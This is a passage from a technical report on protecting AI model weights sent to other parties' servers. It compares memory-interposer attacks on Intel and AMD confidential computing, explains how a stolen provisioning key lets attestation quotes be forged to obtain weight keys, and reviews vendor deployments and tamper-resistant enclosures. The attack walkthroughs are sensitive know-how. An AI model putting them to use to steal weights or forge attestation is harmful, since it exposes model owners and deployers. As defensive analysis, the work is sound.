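Intel's original SGX, for desktop and laptop processors, resisted both kinds of attack. It encrypted the same data differently on every write and could detect old data. According to *TEE.fail*, Intel gave up these guarantees on servers to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills the whole terabyte and would have been far too large for the older design.

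### Four attacks compared

| | WireTap (2025) | Battering RAM (2025) | TEE.fail (2025) | DDRop (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 | DDR5 |
| Interposer's function | Reads ciphertext | Redirects addresses | Reads ciphertext | Discards writes |
| Equipment cost | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | $159 in parts |
| Reported time | About 45 minutes to extract a key | – | Three minutes | Minutes to install |
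| Access | Physical access to the server | Physical access to the server | Physical access and control of the host's kernel | One brief visit, then control of the host's software |
| Processors | Intel 3rd Gen Xeon | Intel 3rd Gen Xeon; AMD with SEV-SNP | Intel 4th and 5th Gen Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 | Intel and AMD server processors with DDR5 |
| Main result | SGX attestation key | SGX memory and provisioning key; forged AMD reports | Intel certification key; forged SGX and TDX quotes | TDX memory; forged TDX measurement |

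DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory. TDX and the newest AMD processors use DDR5, so the first two attacks did not show whether current servers were safe.

The equipment costs far less than earlier estimates. Chuang and colleagues cite a 2020 study that put the price of such a set-up at about $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. KU Leuven puts the cost of Battering RAM at less than €50. The DDRop figure assumes a batch of ten and excludes research and assembly. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) have also published the board designs and firmware for *DDRop*, so a later attacker can skip much of the research.

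Briefly's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* gives 45 minutes for extracting WireTap's key, while Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) includes a description of TEE.fail as a "three-minute attack". These times aren't directly comparable, and neither can include the months of work needed to develop the method. The difference matters more for a technician who has a few minutes alone with a rack than for a recipient with its own data centre, to whom it hardly matters because it can keep a server open for as long as it likes.

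In WireTap, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used the stolen attestation key to forge quotes for Phala and Secret, two networks that run smart contracts inside SGX enclaves. Both networks accepted the forged quotes and released the keys that encrypt the contracts' data. The researchers then used those keys to decrypt the data across each network.

Battering RAM is an active attack that makes two addresses lead to the same physical memory, so the attacker can read and change protected data through the second one. De Meulemeester, Van Bulck and Oswald (2026) used it to read and write SGX memory freely and to extract the key SGX uses to certify its attestation. They also forged attestation reports and planted lasting backdoors in confidential VMs on up-to-date AMD systems, despite the latest firmware defences.

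### Why one Intel key is enough

An Intel quote is trustworthy only if the server's provisioning certification key (PCK) stays secret. An Intel enclave holds this key and uses it to certify only attestation keys that come from Intel's quoting enclave.

TEE.fail extracted the PCK by watching the memory bus during a single signing operation. Chuang and colleagues then generated their own attestation key outside any enclave, certified it with the stolen PCK, and signed whatever measurements they wanted. The verifier also checks the quoting enclave's measurement, but that measurement is also signed with the PCK, so the attacker can forge it. The server had Intel's best status, "UpToDate".

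SGX and TDX share this part of the chain, so a flaw in SGX's enclave protection also undermines TDX. An attacker doesn't have to break into a TDX virtual machine to forge TDX quotes.

After stealing the PCK, an attacker no longer needs physical access to the machine. The key is a short string of bytes that the attacker can copy, sell or use from another country. Anyone who has it can sign false quotes on any computer, including one with no TEE.

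AMD's attestation key is harder to reach this way because it isn't kept in main memory. On a Zen 5 server, Chuang and colleagues instead extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running inside a confidential VM with ciphertext hiding available. OpenSSL's code was constant-time, meaning its running time doesn't depend on the key, but that doesn't prevent ciphertext from repeating. A thief with a VM's private TLS key could carry out the relay attacks on attested TLS and collect the data key on another machine.

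### How TEE.fail borrowed a GPU's evidence

Chuang and colleagues took a genuine attestation report from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own, without compromising the GPU itself.

This worked because the GPU's report didn't identify the VM that was using the GPU. dstack, the system the team attacked, relied on the processor's quote to link the two, and the team could forge that quote with the stolen PCK. The team then ran two applications built on dstack, a host for programming notebooks and a front end to a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without TEE protection.

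Tying GPU evidence more tightly to a VM would stop attackers from borrowing it, and owners of weights should want that. But it wouldn't protect the weights from an attacker who can forge a processor quote. The key release service sends the data key to software on the main processor, which decrypts the model before any of it reaches a GPU, so the attacker would have the weights before the GPU's identity mattered.

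### How DDRop forges a measurement without stealing a key

TDX uses tables to determine which physical memory each confidential VM can reach, and only the TDX module may write to them. When the module clears a new table, the DDRop attack discards the writes, so the table keeps old contents that the attacker has prepared. The attacker's own VM can then reach any address in the server's memory. The DDRop paper reports that this step works every time.

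The attacker can use this access in two ways. One is to corrupt the protected settings of a victim's VM, including its debug flag. The attacker can't choose the new value, because the settings are encrypted under a different key and any change decrypts to random bits. Each attempt therefore has a 50% chance of turning debugging on. If it succeeds, the host copies the VM's memory unencrypted and restores the original settings.

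The weights' owner would probably not notice this. The verifier checks the debug flag before releasing the key, and the recipient can wait until afterwards to enable debugging. If the VM has a lease, its next quote shows debugging off again. By then the recipient has copied the data key or whatever part of the model was in the VM's memory.

An attacker can also forge attestation evidence by starting a VM with a backdoor and overwriting its launch measurement with that of the approved loader. The TDX module then reports the false value, and Intel's genuine quoting enclave signs it. The owner can't rely on the four runtime registers to detect this, because software inside the VM extends them and malicious firmware can record the expected hashes.

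The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers call DDRop the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, rather than only read data from it. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that its effect on AMD is more limited.

### What a forged quote means for model weights

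Suppose five companies each release a model to any TDX server with current firmware. A customer of all five buys one such server, extracts its PCK and puts the server back in the rack. The customer then uses an ordinary laptop to ask each company's key release service for a data key.

Each service sends a fresh nonce. The laptop generates a key pair, writes a quote with the approved measurements, debugging off and the correct report data, and signs it with the extracted key. The quote passes all six of the verifier's checks, and the laptop receives five data keys. The customer already has the five encrypted model files, because the companies sent them by ordinary cloud storage, and can now decrypt them even though none of the models' loaders ever ran.

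The damage depends on the release policy. If attestation is the only check, anyone with a stolen provisioning certification key (PCK) can forge a quote and obtain the weights. If the service also requires a customer's credentials, the attacker needs those too and can request only the models that customer may run. If the policy names particular chips, the forged quote fails unless the stolen key belongs to one of them, which is why custody endorsements matter so much.

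A log of key releases might reveal the theft afterwards, because a forged quote still needs the stolen PCK's certificate, which contains the original chip's number. An owner could look for one chip that requests several models, or that starts the same model more often than one server plausibly could. The five companies in the example would each see only one request, so they would have to compare logs to notice. By then the customer would have the weights, and revoking the PCK would only prevent further releases.

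An interposer can also attack the application directly, so protecting Intel's attestation enclaves better would not be enough. Chuang and colleagues showed this on Secret, the smart-contract network that WireTap had also broken. The network's validators all share one master key. The team extracted one node's private key from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key, without needing the PCK. If an owner gives every recipient the same data key, all the copies are likewise only as secure as the least protected server.

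### How the chip makers respond

Intel says these attacks are outside what its memory encryption protects against. Its response to WireTap and Battering RAM refers to a 2021 Intel paper and says the encryption provides limited confidentiality and "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities". Intel therefore didn't plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public list of vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the later attack doesn't change this position.

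AMD takes the same position. It says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because "physical vector attacks are out of scope". It says the same in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* about attacks that, like Battering RAM, make two addresses share one piece of memory. Both companies also told the DDRop team that its attack falls outside their threat models.

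AMD has released fixes for at least one physical attack even though it considered the attack out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the attack, which could run an attacker's code on the secure processor. AMD released the fixes in December 2025 as an extra layer of defence. It could correct this flaw in firmware, whereas changing the memory encryption requires new hardware.

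NVIDIA responded to TEE.fail by saying that physical controls, together with protections such as Intel TDX, reduce the risk to its GPUs. These measures offer little protection to a model's owner when the recipient of the weights has the server, because the recipient runs the physical controls and TEE.fail defeats TDX.

Intel and AMD documented these limits before the attacks, so they haven't broken a technical promise. But the industry advertises confidential computing as protection from the cloud provider, and a provider's staff can reach the memory modules. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that someone could tamper with a server during delivery, or a government could compel access. When the server is in the recipient's own building, the chip makers' protections exclude the attacker the weights' owner is worried about, and RAND's requirement for physical protection at SL4 remains unmet.

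### Which defences would change the result?

Intel told the TEE.fail team that it can't fix the memory encryption engine with a microcode update, and Sakurai thinks that, as of 2026, waiting for robust hardware fixes is unrealistic. Some partial defences exist.

TDX normally runs in a mode called logical integrity. In the stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, the processor attaches a cryptographic tag to encrypted data and checks the tag when it reads the data. Intel recommends this mode against attacks like Battering RAM and offers it on 5th Gen Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors. It would also block DDRop's attack on another VM's debug flag, because the attacker can't produce a valid tag under the victim's key.

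The mode doesn't stop DDRop from forging a measurement, because in that attack the attacker tampers with a VM under its own key. A tag also can't show that data is current, since old data comes with a tag that was valid when the processor wrote it. The mode doesn't help against TEE.fail either, because that attack only reads data. An owner should prefer servers with this mode on, but shouldn't count it as protection from a recipient who can open the case.

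**Detecting the interposer.** The first DDR5 interposers needed bulky equipment and slowed the memory down, so a check of the memory's speed might have found them. But DDRop runs at full speed on a compact board. The recipient also controls the start-up firmware that sets up the memory, which is a problem for any software check. Someone who opens the server could see an added board, but an attacker could instead swap in a modified memory module, which would be harder to recognise.

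Sakurai suggests resetting the platform identity of newly acquired servers. This protects against an earlier theft of the key only if the owner's policy lists the new identity. If the policy accepts every Intel-certified chip, the stolen key keeps working until Intel revokes its certificate or the owner requires a newer TCB level. A reset does not protect against a recipient who still has the machine, because the recipient can extract the new key in the same way.

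Chuang and colleagues say more research is needed into encryption that covers a terabyte of memory without giving up the older guarantees. To stop both kinds of attack, the processor would have to produce different ciphertext with every write and keep a trustworthy record of which version is current. Maintaining that record uses memory and slows the system, which is partly why Intel abandoned the earlier design.

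Chip makers sell some protection against people who open the package. According to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, AMD's new Versal chips have a layer of sensors that detects physical attacks and prevents the chip from starting. Versal chips aren't EPYC server processors, though, and AMD doesn't expect samples until the second half of 2027.

### Can measurements of a GPU reveal the weights?

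A recipient could also measure the GPU while it runs the model, without touching the memory. The energy a chip uses for a multiplication and the radio signal it emits both depend slightly on the numbers involved. An attacker who knows the inputs can guess values for a weight, predict how the energy use would vary over many inputs for each guess, and choose the guess that best fits the measurements.

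BarraCUDA, an attack on the general-purpose cores of NVIDIA's GPUs, recovered a neural network's weights in this way from Jetson boards, small computers for robots and cameras. *Kraken* (2026) extended the method to Tensor Cores, the specialised units that do most of the matrix multiplication in current models, and extracted weights with a probe close to the chip. The researchers also detected emissions, from one metre away and through glass, from a GPU running language models. This exploratory experiment showed that information about the model leaks that far, but it didn't reconstruct a language model.

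*Energon* (2025) used power and temperature readings that ordinary software can obtain on a shared GPU, so the attacker didn't have to open the hardware. It identified the family of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with 89% accuracy on average. It also determined features such as the number of layers and attention heads, but it didn't recover weights. All the models were public, so the researchers could learn each model's pattern in advance. A private model with an unfamiliar design would be harder to identify.

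Confidential mode can't fully hide a model's structure either, since the recipient can measure the power that the server draws from the wall.

Recovering a frontier model's weights from a data-centre GPU is a much larger task than anything Kraken or Energon demonstrated. Such a GPU performs thousands of multiplications at the same moment, often for many users at once, so the signal from any one weight is faint. The attacker normally knows only the input to the first layer and has to work out the later ones, which lets errors build up. The number of weights is a further obstacle. Even a method that recovered 1,000 weights per second would need about 32 years for a trillion-weight model:

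10¹² weights ÷ 1,000 per second = 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years

An attacker with measuring equipment would do better to target the 32-byte data key while the loader decrypts the model, though neither Kraken nor Energon tested this. For a recipient with an Intel server and $1,000, forging an attestation quote is currently the more practical way to get the weights.

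## Who releases weights this way today?

Two outside evaluators have tested a Google model inside an attested enclave that held the model's secret weights. NVIDIA and its partners offer developers a way to run proprietary models on a customer's own servers. But there is little public evidence that any developer relies on attestation to protect its most valuable weights from a customer who has the machine.

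| System | Stage | Hardware | Who checks evidence and releases keys | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's self-hosted architecture | Published design, on sale through partners | AMD or Intel confidential VM, NVIDIA GPUs | Fortanix's software, under the model provider's policy | The parties to a deployment agree on measurements |
| Gemini on customers' premises | On sale | NVIDIA B200 and B300 GPUs | Not publicly described | Not publicly described |
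| Google DeepMind's evaluation pilots | Two completed in 2026 | Intel TDX, one NVIDIA H100 | Google's service checks the evidence, and Google sends the weights directly | Published reference values, but nobody outside can reproduce the builds |
| Anthropic's loader | In development in June 2025 | Separate VM with a TPM | A keyserver | Nothing yet |

No independent security audit of any of these systems appears to be public.

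### NVIDIA's design for customers' own servers

The most detailed design is *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines*, a reference architecture that NVIDIA last updated on 1 June 2026. It is meant for developers whose customers want to keep their data on their own machines. A developer can keep its weights secret by offering the model over the internet, but it then sees the customer's data. Publishing the weights avoids this but makes them available to everyone. NVIDIA presents confidential computing as a way to protect both the weights and the data.

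The design divides responsibility among several parties:

| Party | Controls | Trusted to | Must not get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, VM image, key-release policy | Define the approved software | Access to the customer's systems and stored data |
| Data owner | Users, inputs, logging rules | Decide what data enters the model | Readable weights or keys |
| Platform operator | Server, firmware, network, storage | Launch the VM correctly and keep it running | Weights, keys or the VM's memory |
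| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | Attestation client, measurement tools | Implement and patch the protection | Weight keys, unless it runs key release |
| Key-release authority | Reference values, verifier's policy | Apply the policy and keep records | Control of the host or VM, by default |

A customer with its own data centre can be both data owner and platform operator, so the party that must not see the weights also has physical access to the server. According to NVIDIA, people with privileged access to the host, network or data centre shouldn't be able to see the weights "through normal platform control". That claim covers an administrator who logs in to the host and tries to read the VM's memory, but not one who physically opens the server.

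NVIDIA lists these threats as outside the protection:

- a malicious VM image from the model provider
- vulnerable inference software inside the VM
- an application that logs prompts and answers
- a compromised administrator of the attestation or key release service
- side channels
- physical attack
- denial of service

A malicious image or careless logging mainly threatens the customer's data. Vulnerable software, a compromised administrator, side channels and physical attacks can all expose the weights. NVIDIA describes theft by the infrastructure's owner as the biggest risk to model providers, but its design addresses this risk only if the owner attacks through software.

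The exclusion of compromised administrators also matters more on a customer's premises. NVIDIA's example uses two products from the security company Fortanix, one to check attestation evidence and one to hold the keys. Fortanix can run them as an online service, or the customer can manage its own installation. NVIDIA says the model provider controls the key policy, but a customer that manages the installation may be able to change that policy or copy the keys. The model provider should therefore insist on running both products itself or having Fortanix run them.

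NVIDIA reports validating the design on Dell servers, each with two AMD EPYC 9555 processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs. The GPUs have 96 GB of memory each:

8 × 96 GB = 768 GB

A model with a trillion one-byte weights wouldn't fit, although NVIDIA also supports larger systems. The processors are from AMD's Zen 5 generation, on which researchers have demonstrated both the TEE.fail and Mior attacks. AMD released its firmware fix for Mior in August, two months after NVIDIA last updated the document, so an owner has to set a newer minimum firmware version itself. NVIDIA also lists AMD's older Milan processors as suitable, although Shen and Qin's attack makes them unsafe in a customer's possession.

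The choice of GPU may add another physical weakness. The RTX PRO 6000 has separate memory chips on its circuit board, while the H100's memory is inside the GPU's package. If the weights are unencrypted in that memory, as Gu and colleagues concluded for the H100, they cross the board in readable form. Tapping such fast connections would be difficult, and nobody attempted it in the published attacks on server memory. An owner should still ask NVIDIA whether this memory is encrypted before sending weights to such a server.

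### Commercial use

Fortanix sells this arrangement to model owners. It packages the encrypted model in a confidential VM image and releases the key after both the processor and the GPU pass attestation. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists two uses on customers' premises: Dell offers proprietary models from SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, on Blackwell GPUs, and the speech-recognition company Deepgram uses Fortanix to keep its voice models encrypted. These are suppliers' claims, and they don't show which versions of the models customers receive or what stops a customer from opening the server.

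Google also offers Gemini models on customers' premises, through a managed system called Google Distributed Cloud. NVIDIA says the system can run without a connection to outside networks and is aimed at customers in government, healthcare and finance. Google Cloud says the hardware includes B200 systems from Dell, and Dell has since announced a version with B300 GPUs.

The announcements mostly promise to protect users' prompts and fine-tuning data. But a 2025 announcement, as printed by IT-Online, also says that confidential computing secures "sensitive code in the Gemini models" from unauthorised access, so Google seems to want to protect the model from the customer too. The public material doesn't explain who holds the decryption key, whether customers can check any measurements, or how Google guards against a customer with an interposer.

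Developers don't yet have a common format for stating which machines may receive their weights. OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, proposed one in September 2026 called the Weight Custody Manifest. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips. The manifest could make release policies easier to write and compare, but it can't detect an attestation key extracted from hardware, so it wouldn't stop a recipient who can carry out the TEE.fail attack.

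### Anthropic's design

Based on public statements, the 2025 work by Anthropic and Pattern Labs (now Irregular) is still a design. Anthropic called it "just a sketch" and said it was too soon to predict what features might follow. Anthropic was also working on a system of this kind for its own use, but doesn't appear to have announced that it is running. Irregular also presents the white paper as research.

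In Anthropic's version, most of the inference software runs outside the trusted part, so engineers can change it often without putting the weights at risk. A small loader in a separate VM decrypts the weights and sends them to the accelerator. The loader accepts only programs that Anthropic's build server has signed, which ensures that several engineers have reviewed them. A TPM supplies the attestation evidence that the keyserver checks.

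Anthropic was also considering independent keyservers, so that its own keyserver wouldn't be the only check on which software to trust. Another idea was to have the loader run the model only with a signature from a safety classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests. These features could help an owner that ships weights elsewhere, but Anthropic's design is for servers that it uses itself.

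### Releases to evaluators

The best-documented releases are to evaluators, which want to keep their test questions secret. Testing a model over the internet reveals the questions to the developer, and if they end up in training data, later scores will be misleading. An evaluator can avoid this by running the model on its own machines, but then it needs the weights. Running the test inside an enclave can hide the questions from the developer and the weights from the evaluator.

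OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the enclave, which ran on Microsoft's cloud with AMD SEV-SNP and an H100. Anthropic released no secret weights in the trial. The public model GPT-2 stood in for its models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. The trial took 28 minutes even with everyone on one call, though moving and processing the data took only 71 seconds of that.

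*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced tests by two evaluators of a proprietary Gemini model from Google DeepMind. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unpublished questions from the industry group MLCommons on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content in Singapore.

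The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model that ran on a single H100 with 80 GB of memory. The server, in Google's cloud, also used Intel TDX. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure:

1. One party starts the enclave with OpenMined's software, PySyft. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers over it.
2. Both parties request attestation evidence and check it.
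3. The developer sends in the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator sends in its questions and test code. Both use encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
4. Each party reviews the other's code, and nothing runs until both approve.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the parties have chosen, and shuts down.

Here the developer sends the weights instead of just a key after attestation. This is practical for a small model and a single test, but slow for a large model that has to restart often.

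The fourth step is difficult because the code may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues solve this by letting each party hide parts of its code, as long as software in the enclave confirms that the hidden parts call only approved functions. An approved function might add two matrices but couldn't open a network connection. The evaluator can then be fairly confident, without being able to read the hidden code, that it won't send the evaluator's questions out.

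The pilot didn't fully achieve this. Some of Gemini's code used proprietary functions that Google's engineers couldn't replace within the project, so AVERI had to accept code that nobody outside Google could inspect. The enclave's operating system has public source code and reference values, but outsiders can't reproduce the builds because that requires private signing keys. Google's own service also signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues acknowledge all three limits, which mainly affect the evaluators because they want to keep their questions from Google.

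The pilot was an easy case for protecting the weights because Google owned both the model and the server, so the evaluators never had physical access. It showed that an enclave can let remote users test secret weights without receiving a copy, but it didn't test whether the enclave could protect the weights from someone with physical access to the server.

Trask and colleagues also overstate the physical protection. They write that breaking the enclave's guarantees would require a cloud provider and a chip maker to collude, and that a provider couldn't recover the data by physically inspecting the memory. The TEE.fail attack did recover protected data through physical access to the memory, without Intel's help. In this pilot, such an attack would have threatened the evaluators' questions, but if a government institute hosted the server, it would threaten the developer's weights.

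Some evaluators need to see more than a model's answers. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts enclaves, describes a design by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain that would let auditors record a model's internal activity and alter that activity to see how the answers change. The enclave would monitor and restrict what leaves it, and the restrictions would have to be tight because a layer's inputs and outputs can reveal its weights.

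*Attestable Audits* (2025) presents a prototype that runs safety benchmarks inside AWS Nitro Enclaves and publishes signed results in a public registry, so users can check that the model they are using has passed. Neither Tinfoil's account nor this prototype shows a developer releasing secret weights.

### Services that protect users' data

Several newer services use the same hardware to protect users' prompts and answers, but their providers don't claim to protect the weights. GitLab's coding assistant, for example, can use a service called Privatemode, which GitLab (2026) says keeps customers' source code encrypted even while a model processes it. The Canadian AI company Cohere launched an encrypted version of its Model Vault in September 2026 for customers who don't want even Cohere to see their data.

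Cohere's *Security Model* describes a confidential VM on Intel or AMD hardware with an NVIDIA GPU. Intel's verification service, Intel Trust Authority, checks the attestation evidence, and the customer's software checks Intel's result before sending any data. Cohere says outsiders can audit and rebuild most of its software, except some firmware from chip makers and cloud providers. When the service launched, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reported that Cohere still planned to publish the full serving software.

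Cohere lists four remaining risks: side channels, attacks that need "deep physical access", traffic patterns, and an operator who switches the service off. Its examples of physical attacks, power analysis and invasive probing of the chip, make such attacks sound harder than they are with a memory interposer. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* also says that a copy of the encrypted memory would be useless to an attacker, but TEE.fail extracted keys from ciphertext alone.

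Apple's Private Cloud Compute is a larger example of one company's model running on another's attested servers. In June 2026, Apple began extending the service to Google Cloud, using Intel TDX, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* promises to protect users' data from everyone, including Apple and Google, but doesn't promise to hide the weights from Google. Google helped Apple build the models, so it may already know much of what they contain.

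Apple says it will publish all the service's binaries and give researchers access to working servers. Google helped build open-source host software so that outsiders can inspect that layer too, according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026). Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

Two of these protections would also help an owner of weights. Apple keeps a tamper-evident ledger of every Google server in the service, which can be used as a list of known machines. For components that could leak users' data, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent vendors' chips, so someone who extracted an Intel key would still have to defeat the second chip. On a customer's premises, the second chip would help only if it could resist a customer with time and tools.

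## Do transported or intermediary devices add assurance?

An owner who can't rely on the chips in a recipient's server can try to add protection outside those chips. The owner can send part of the system by courier, or place its own device between itself and the recipient.

### What does the courier carry?

A courier can carry the encrypted weights, the key that decrypts them, or the computer that will run the model. Delivering the encrypted weights by hand adds little assurance if the owner later releases the key online, because a stolen copy of the file is useless without the key. It does help if the file never crosses a network, because a remote thief who obtains the key then has nothing to decrypt.

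The key is easier to carry but much more dangerous to lose. A courier who has the unencrypted data key can give away the whole model. The owner can prevent this by encrypting the key to the VM's public key, as in the offline exchange for isolated sites, or by sending it inside a security module that checks each request before releasing the key.

The owner gains the most assurance by sending the whole computer. Before it leaves, the owner's staff can check the memory for an interposer, install firmware they built themselves, and read the processor's number directly instead of relying on the recipient to report it. They can also reset the platform's identity, so that a key stolen from the computer earlier no longer matches the release policy. But the inspection only establishes what was in the computer when it left, and the recipient may then keep it for years.

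### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

The clearest public case of hand-delivered weights involves no known enclave. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), a US nuclear weapons laboratory, announced on 30 January that it would install OpenAI's newest reasoning models on its supercomputer Venado. The machine would move to a classified network, where researchers from two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it. OpenAI said in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) that it would work with Microsoft on the project.

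In May 2025, an OpenAI representative accompanied by armed security brought the weights of the o3 model to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, according to Joshua Keating's April 2026 Vox article, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), first published on 8 May, describes the Venado supercomputer as moving to the classified network. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that o3 was running there. The official announcements don't mention briefcases, so that detail depends on Vox.

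Neither the announcements nor Vox's report mentions encryption or attestation, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI used either. OpenAI may well have encrypted the disks for the journey. It is less likely to have released the weights into a confidential VM after attestation. Venado has 2,560 Grace Hopper chips, each pairing a Hopper GPU with an Arm-based processor, and even in 2026 Sakurai had no production Arm hardware on which to test TEE Anchor. If Venado has no confidential VMs, its most privileged administrators can probably read the weights.

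The known protections are physical and legal. Guards escorted the weights to a fenced site, and Vox reports that the laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet. OpenAI also promised that its researchers with security clearances would review how the laboratories use the models, though this addresses misuse more than theft.

Guards make physical attacks harder to hide. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that someone attaching an interposer in a guarded data centre has to bring in the equipment, install it on a live server and come back for the data. Several people would probably know. At Los Alamos, though, the guards work for the recipient. These measures keep outsiders away from the weights, but they don't hide the weights from the laboratory. OpenAI in effect decided to trust its own government with o3, which is reasonable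 for some models and recipients but doesn't help when the owner distrusts the recipient.

### Interception on the way

A server that travels by ordinary freight is out of its owner's sight for days. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked and the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014 describe how the US National Security Agency intercepted network equipment in transit, installed hidden access, and sent it on to the buyers. One photograph shows staff opening a Cisco box. Someone who intercepted an AI server could extract its attestation key, which researchers have done in less than an hour, or swap in a modified memory module.

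The owner can reduce the risk by shipping the server without the weights or the data key, so that an interceptor can only prepare for a later theft. When the server arrives, the owner's staff look inside the case, because a hidden interposer would still work after the server's identity is reset. They then reset the identity and add the new one to the release policy. The key release service sends the data key only after these steps.

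A seal is supposed to show whether anyone opened the case, but published tests give little reason to rely on one. Roger Johnston's team, also at Los Alamos, tried to open seals and close them again without leaving signs an inspector would notice. By the early 2000s the team had studied more than 200 kinds and found that people could defeat them quickly with simple tools. Most were seals for doors, containers and instruments, and the work is two decades old, so newer seals may do better. A numbered seal helps only if the recipient knows the number, has a photograph of the original, and takes the time to check the seal against both.

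Another problem is that by the time the owner finds a broken seal, the weights may already have been stolen, and the owner can't get them back. The evidence is useful if the owner gets it before the key is released, or if the contract sets a penalty that would deter the recipient.

### Enclosures that respond to tampering

A tamper-responding enclosure detects an intrusion and erases its secrets before the intruder can reach them. Banks and certificate authorities have used small devices of this kind for decades. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes how the first generation works. A mesh of electrodes surrounds the circuit board, and the device continuously measures the mesh's resistance. If a drill cuts an electrode, the resistance changes and the device wipes its keys. The device needs a battery to keep monitoring while unplugged, and this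 shortens the device's life.

FIPS 140-3, the US standard for devices that handle cryptographic keys, has four levels. This table condenses the physical requirements from summaries by atsec (2019), a company that tests such devices, and AMD's *Physical Security*.

| Level | Main physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts |
| 2 | An opaque cover that shows signs of tampering |
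| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating, with a response if someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | Detection and response around the entire enclosure, and protection against induced faults |

At Level 4, the device must also protect itself when someone pushes it outside its normal operating conditions, for example by chilling it or changing its voltage. Attackers do this to make a chip skip a check or keep it from erasing its memory.

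Newer designs can work without the battery. Small manufacturing differences give each mesh a slightly different pattern of capacitance (how much charge it stores). The device measures this pattern and derives a key from it. Drilling into the mesh changes the pattern, so the device can no longer derive the key, and everything encrypted with it becomes unreadable. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends exploring such designs for AI chips because they protect a device while it is switched off. This would suit a server in transit. However, heat also changes capacitance, so the design has to tolerate normal temperature changes and still detect a thin drill.

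NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), the standard for Level 4 certificates, says conformance is "not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure". Attackers may also be able to extract keys without opening the enclosure. In 2001, Richard Clayton and Mike Bond of Cambridge University did this to an IBM 4758, a security module with a top-level certificate under an earlier version of the standard, by exploiting a flaw in the commands it accepted.

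### From a security module to a GPU server

Level 4 protection exists almost entirely on small devices. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, found only four such products on sale, from IBM and Private Machines. GPU servers are harder to enclose.

Heat is the most obvious problem. A security module draws tens of watts, and a sealed case can shed that much heat. A server with eight Blackwell GPUs can draw about 14 kilowatts, so air or liquid has to flow through the enclosure, and an attacker could insert a probe through the coolant openings. Designers can bend the channels or run mesh around the pipes, but both add cost and can make cooling worse.

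Cables raise a similar difficulty because every link that leaves the enclosure needs encryption. Sealing each Hopper GPU separately, for example, would leave readable data on the NVLink wires. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists cooling and the fast links between chips as unsolved problems for anti-tamper hardware, and notes that evidence of practical success is limited.

The enclosure also has more to erase. A security module wipes a few keys, but a GPU probably holds the weights themselves in readable form. An NVIDIA B200 has about 180 GB of memory, which it can write at roughly 8,000 GB per second. Overwriting it takes at least:

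180 GB ÷ 8,000 GB per second = 0.0225 seconds

That is fast enough to finish before a drill gets through the enclosure, provided the GPU still works and has power. An attacker would try to disable the GPU and cut its power. Cutting the power also clears this kind of memory, but more slowly when the chips are very cold. If the GPU encrypted its memory, the enclosure would only have to erase one key.

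False alarms matter more at this scale. If each enclosure triggers by mistake once in ten years, a site with 1,000 of them will have about 100 false alarms a year, or two a week. An enclosure that only erases secrets can recover through another key release, but one that permanently disables the accelerator would destroy expensive hardware with every false alarm. Routine maintenance, such as opening the case to replace a failed fan, would also trigger the enclosure.

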